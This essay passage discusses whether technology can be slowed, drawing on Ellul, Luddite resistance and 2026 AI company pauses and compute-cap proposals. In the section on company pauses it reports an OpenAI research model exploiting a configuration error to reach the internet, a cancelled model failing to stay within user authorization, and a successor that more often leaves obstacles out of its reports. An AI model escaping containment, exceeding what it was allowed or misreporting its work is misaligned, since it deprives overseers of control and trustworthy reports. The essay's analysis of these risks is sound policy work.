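Like Ellul, Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions, such as the aluminium smelting process that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered in 1886. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, tax officials and cities built on grids. Such coincidences suggest that someone will find a method if many people need it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a government can forbid the method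 afterwards. The essay includes the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations made, but the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals for centuries without building carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because new medicines could save people who are alive now, so they think a few years' difference in timing matters a great deal. But it may matter just as much to people who want time to work out safeguards. Barnett and colleagues also don't discuss who would run an economy that needed no workers. They largely agree with Kulveit and colleagues about where competition leads, but they count the material benefits without asking whether people would keep any influence.

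Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others. They could, for instance, fund tools that make workers more productive before agents that replace them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, but several may be within reach at once, so people may still be able to choose which to develop first. After the Second World War, for example, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, and Air Force funding helped decide which one they developed.

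For most jobs, AI also has a substitute in the people who already do the work. By the rule in the Mechanize essay, refusal should be possible as long as people do the work about as well for nearly the same cost, and should become harder as the gap widens. That is a reason to set limits early, and it makes timing more important than the stream metaphor suggests.

### Ellul's exceptions and changes of mind

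Ellul never thought the outcome as fixed as the founders of Mechanize do. In his foreword to the revised American edition, he listed three things that could prove his forecast wrong. A general war might destroy so much that the technological society ended. A growing number of people might see the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to upset the course of events. Or God might intervene. People could sensibly plan only for the second. Ellul acted on it himself in the 1970s, when he campaigned against the French government's plans for mass tourism on the coast near Bordeaux.

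In *Changer de révolution* (1982) he went further. He thought small computers might let people work in small, self-governing groups, without the large organizations that earlier machines had required. He believed this would require Western countries to turn their industry toward helping poor ones, give up military power and the centralized state, and cut working hours drastically. They would have to act soon, before existing organizations absorbed the new machines.

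By *The Technological Bluff* (1988), Ellul had decided that the chance to redirect technique was gone. Governments and large firms had fitted computers into their existing work, which had strengthened the whole system. He still thought people could use small gaps in it. But he had first said that technique could be redirected for a few years, and then that it no longer could, which makes his theory a claim about timing and no longer a general law.

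David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Jedlička uses British railways as an example of how early choices last. Companies had built their tracks to different widths, and an Act of 1846 settled which would be standard. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models for anyone to run, to have similarly lasting effects.

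### Resistance as feedback

Jedlička objects that every feedback in "Gradual Disempowerment" makes matters worse. He thinks such accounts leave out the people who would fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička thinks people who lose their work, or fear they will, organize against whoever gains. He imagines an AI resistance movement facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry.

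His historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He admits that their direct effect was often short-lived. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. It hanged 19 of the Swing rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged the farm labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because threshing machines were slow to return. Once again, people had managed to refuse a technique whose advantage was small, since southern England had more labourers than winter work and the machines had not saved farmers much.

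The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which Jedlička also mentions, had a clearer result. After 148 days the studios agreed not to credit AI as an author or make writers use it. The writers won because the studios needed their scripts. Such collective action is therefore a form of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Jedlička shows that people resist, but whether they succeed depends on how much they can still withhold.

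His best answer is that workers who expect to become dispensable in ten years have a reason to strike now. He notes that many of those at risk are highly skilled and better placed to organize than weavers were. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the social order that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived. "Gradual Disempowerment" has a gap here, because it describes people's expectations as mostly making things worse, as when students stop training for jobs they think AI will take.

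Jedlička adds that AI will spread differently in different places. The European Union has strong traditions of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, and the United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures. He doubts that these paths will all end in the same "global and permanent" loss of influence. But competition between countries can favor some of these approaches over others. If the more cautious countries fall behind economically or militarily, the differences between countries may affect only the order in which people lose influence.

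### The AI companies' pauses

AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing over whether they could slow down. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. In the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new one, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear example of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

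*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Ellul thought people pursued technical progress because they were enthusiastic about it, but the signatories had serious doubts and kept working.

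In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the environments meant to contain them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI repaired its systems, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

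Ellul called the instruments that technicians build to control technique "techniques of the second degree". OpenAI, for example, used more agents to test the containment of its agents. The repairs may well have made the company safer, but they also made it more dependent on AI to monitor its AI systems.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the successor as the company's model for the hardest projects and says it gives better results with less computation.

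The safety report for the new model is less reassuring. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that this is the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The new release therefore shares at least part of the fault for which OpenAI held back the cancelled model, though it may still be an improvement on that model, since OpenAI doesn't compare the two on this measure.

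On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next main model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no accident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to working on safeguards and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time. He was prepared to extend the delay if the security work was not far enough along by January.

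These decisions refute the claim that companies use every technique as soon as they have it, though the companies held back only for days or weeks. They also count against the idea that competition leaves no room for restraint. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when most companies would be eager to show investors how fast they were growing. But no one gave up a technique. OpenAI held back a product with a defect and sold a newer one, and Anthropic postponed a step that it still meant to take.

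The pauses dealt with models that might escape control or do things nobody had asked for, and didn't affect how many decisions customers hand over to AI. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any model misbehaving, so a company could take every one of these precautions and still contribute to it.

### Whether rivals would take the lead

Amodei does not think companies can solve the problem by themselves, and he wants the United States to put limits into law. His proposals include outside evaluators with the same access as employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

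Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making the most advanced AI safe will take many years, much longer than any lead the United States has.

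ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones. They keep up partly by training on the output of American models and copying methods that others have already shown to work. Without this, ChinaTalk thinks, they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

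Limits on computing would reduce the United States' lead more, but by less than one might expect, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing would lose only about a third of a step. If these estimates are roughly right, the fear that rivals will undercut any limit is exaggerated when delays are short.

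Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that no company use more than 15 per cent of its computing to make models more capable, compared with 64 per cent in their example. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI research by a year. They think this is most likely too little unless governments use the year to agree on something more lasting.

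A year is longer than China's present lag and close to what ChinaTalk estimates the lag would be if Chinese companies had no one to follow. This rough comparison suggests that the United States could slow down alone for some months and possibly for a year, but the many years Lifland wants would need China's agreement.

The cap would lower the risk of a sudden loss of control, but it could also speed up a gradual one unless governments limited which decisions firms and officials may hand over to AI. Larsen and Dean would move the computing to safety research and to serving customers. With more computing for customers, AI would probably become cheaper to use, and firms would have more reason to replace people with existing models.

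An international agreement to limit AI training would be harder to keep than the ozone treaty. A factory that secretly used CFCs got slightly cheaper foam, but a government that secretly trained a much stronger AI might gain a military advantage that others could not undo. Inspectors could look for the large numbers of chips and the great deal of electricity that such training takes. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, so violations would become harder to detect each year.
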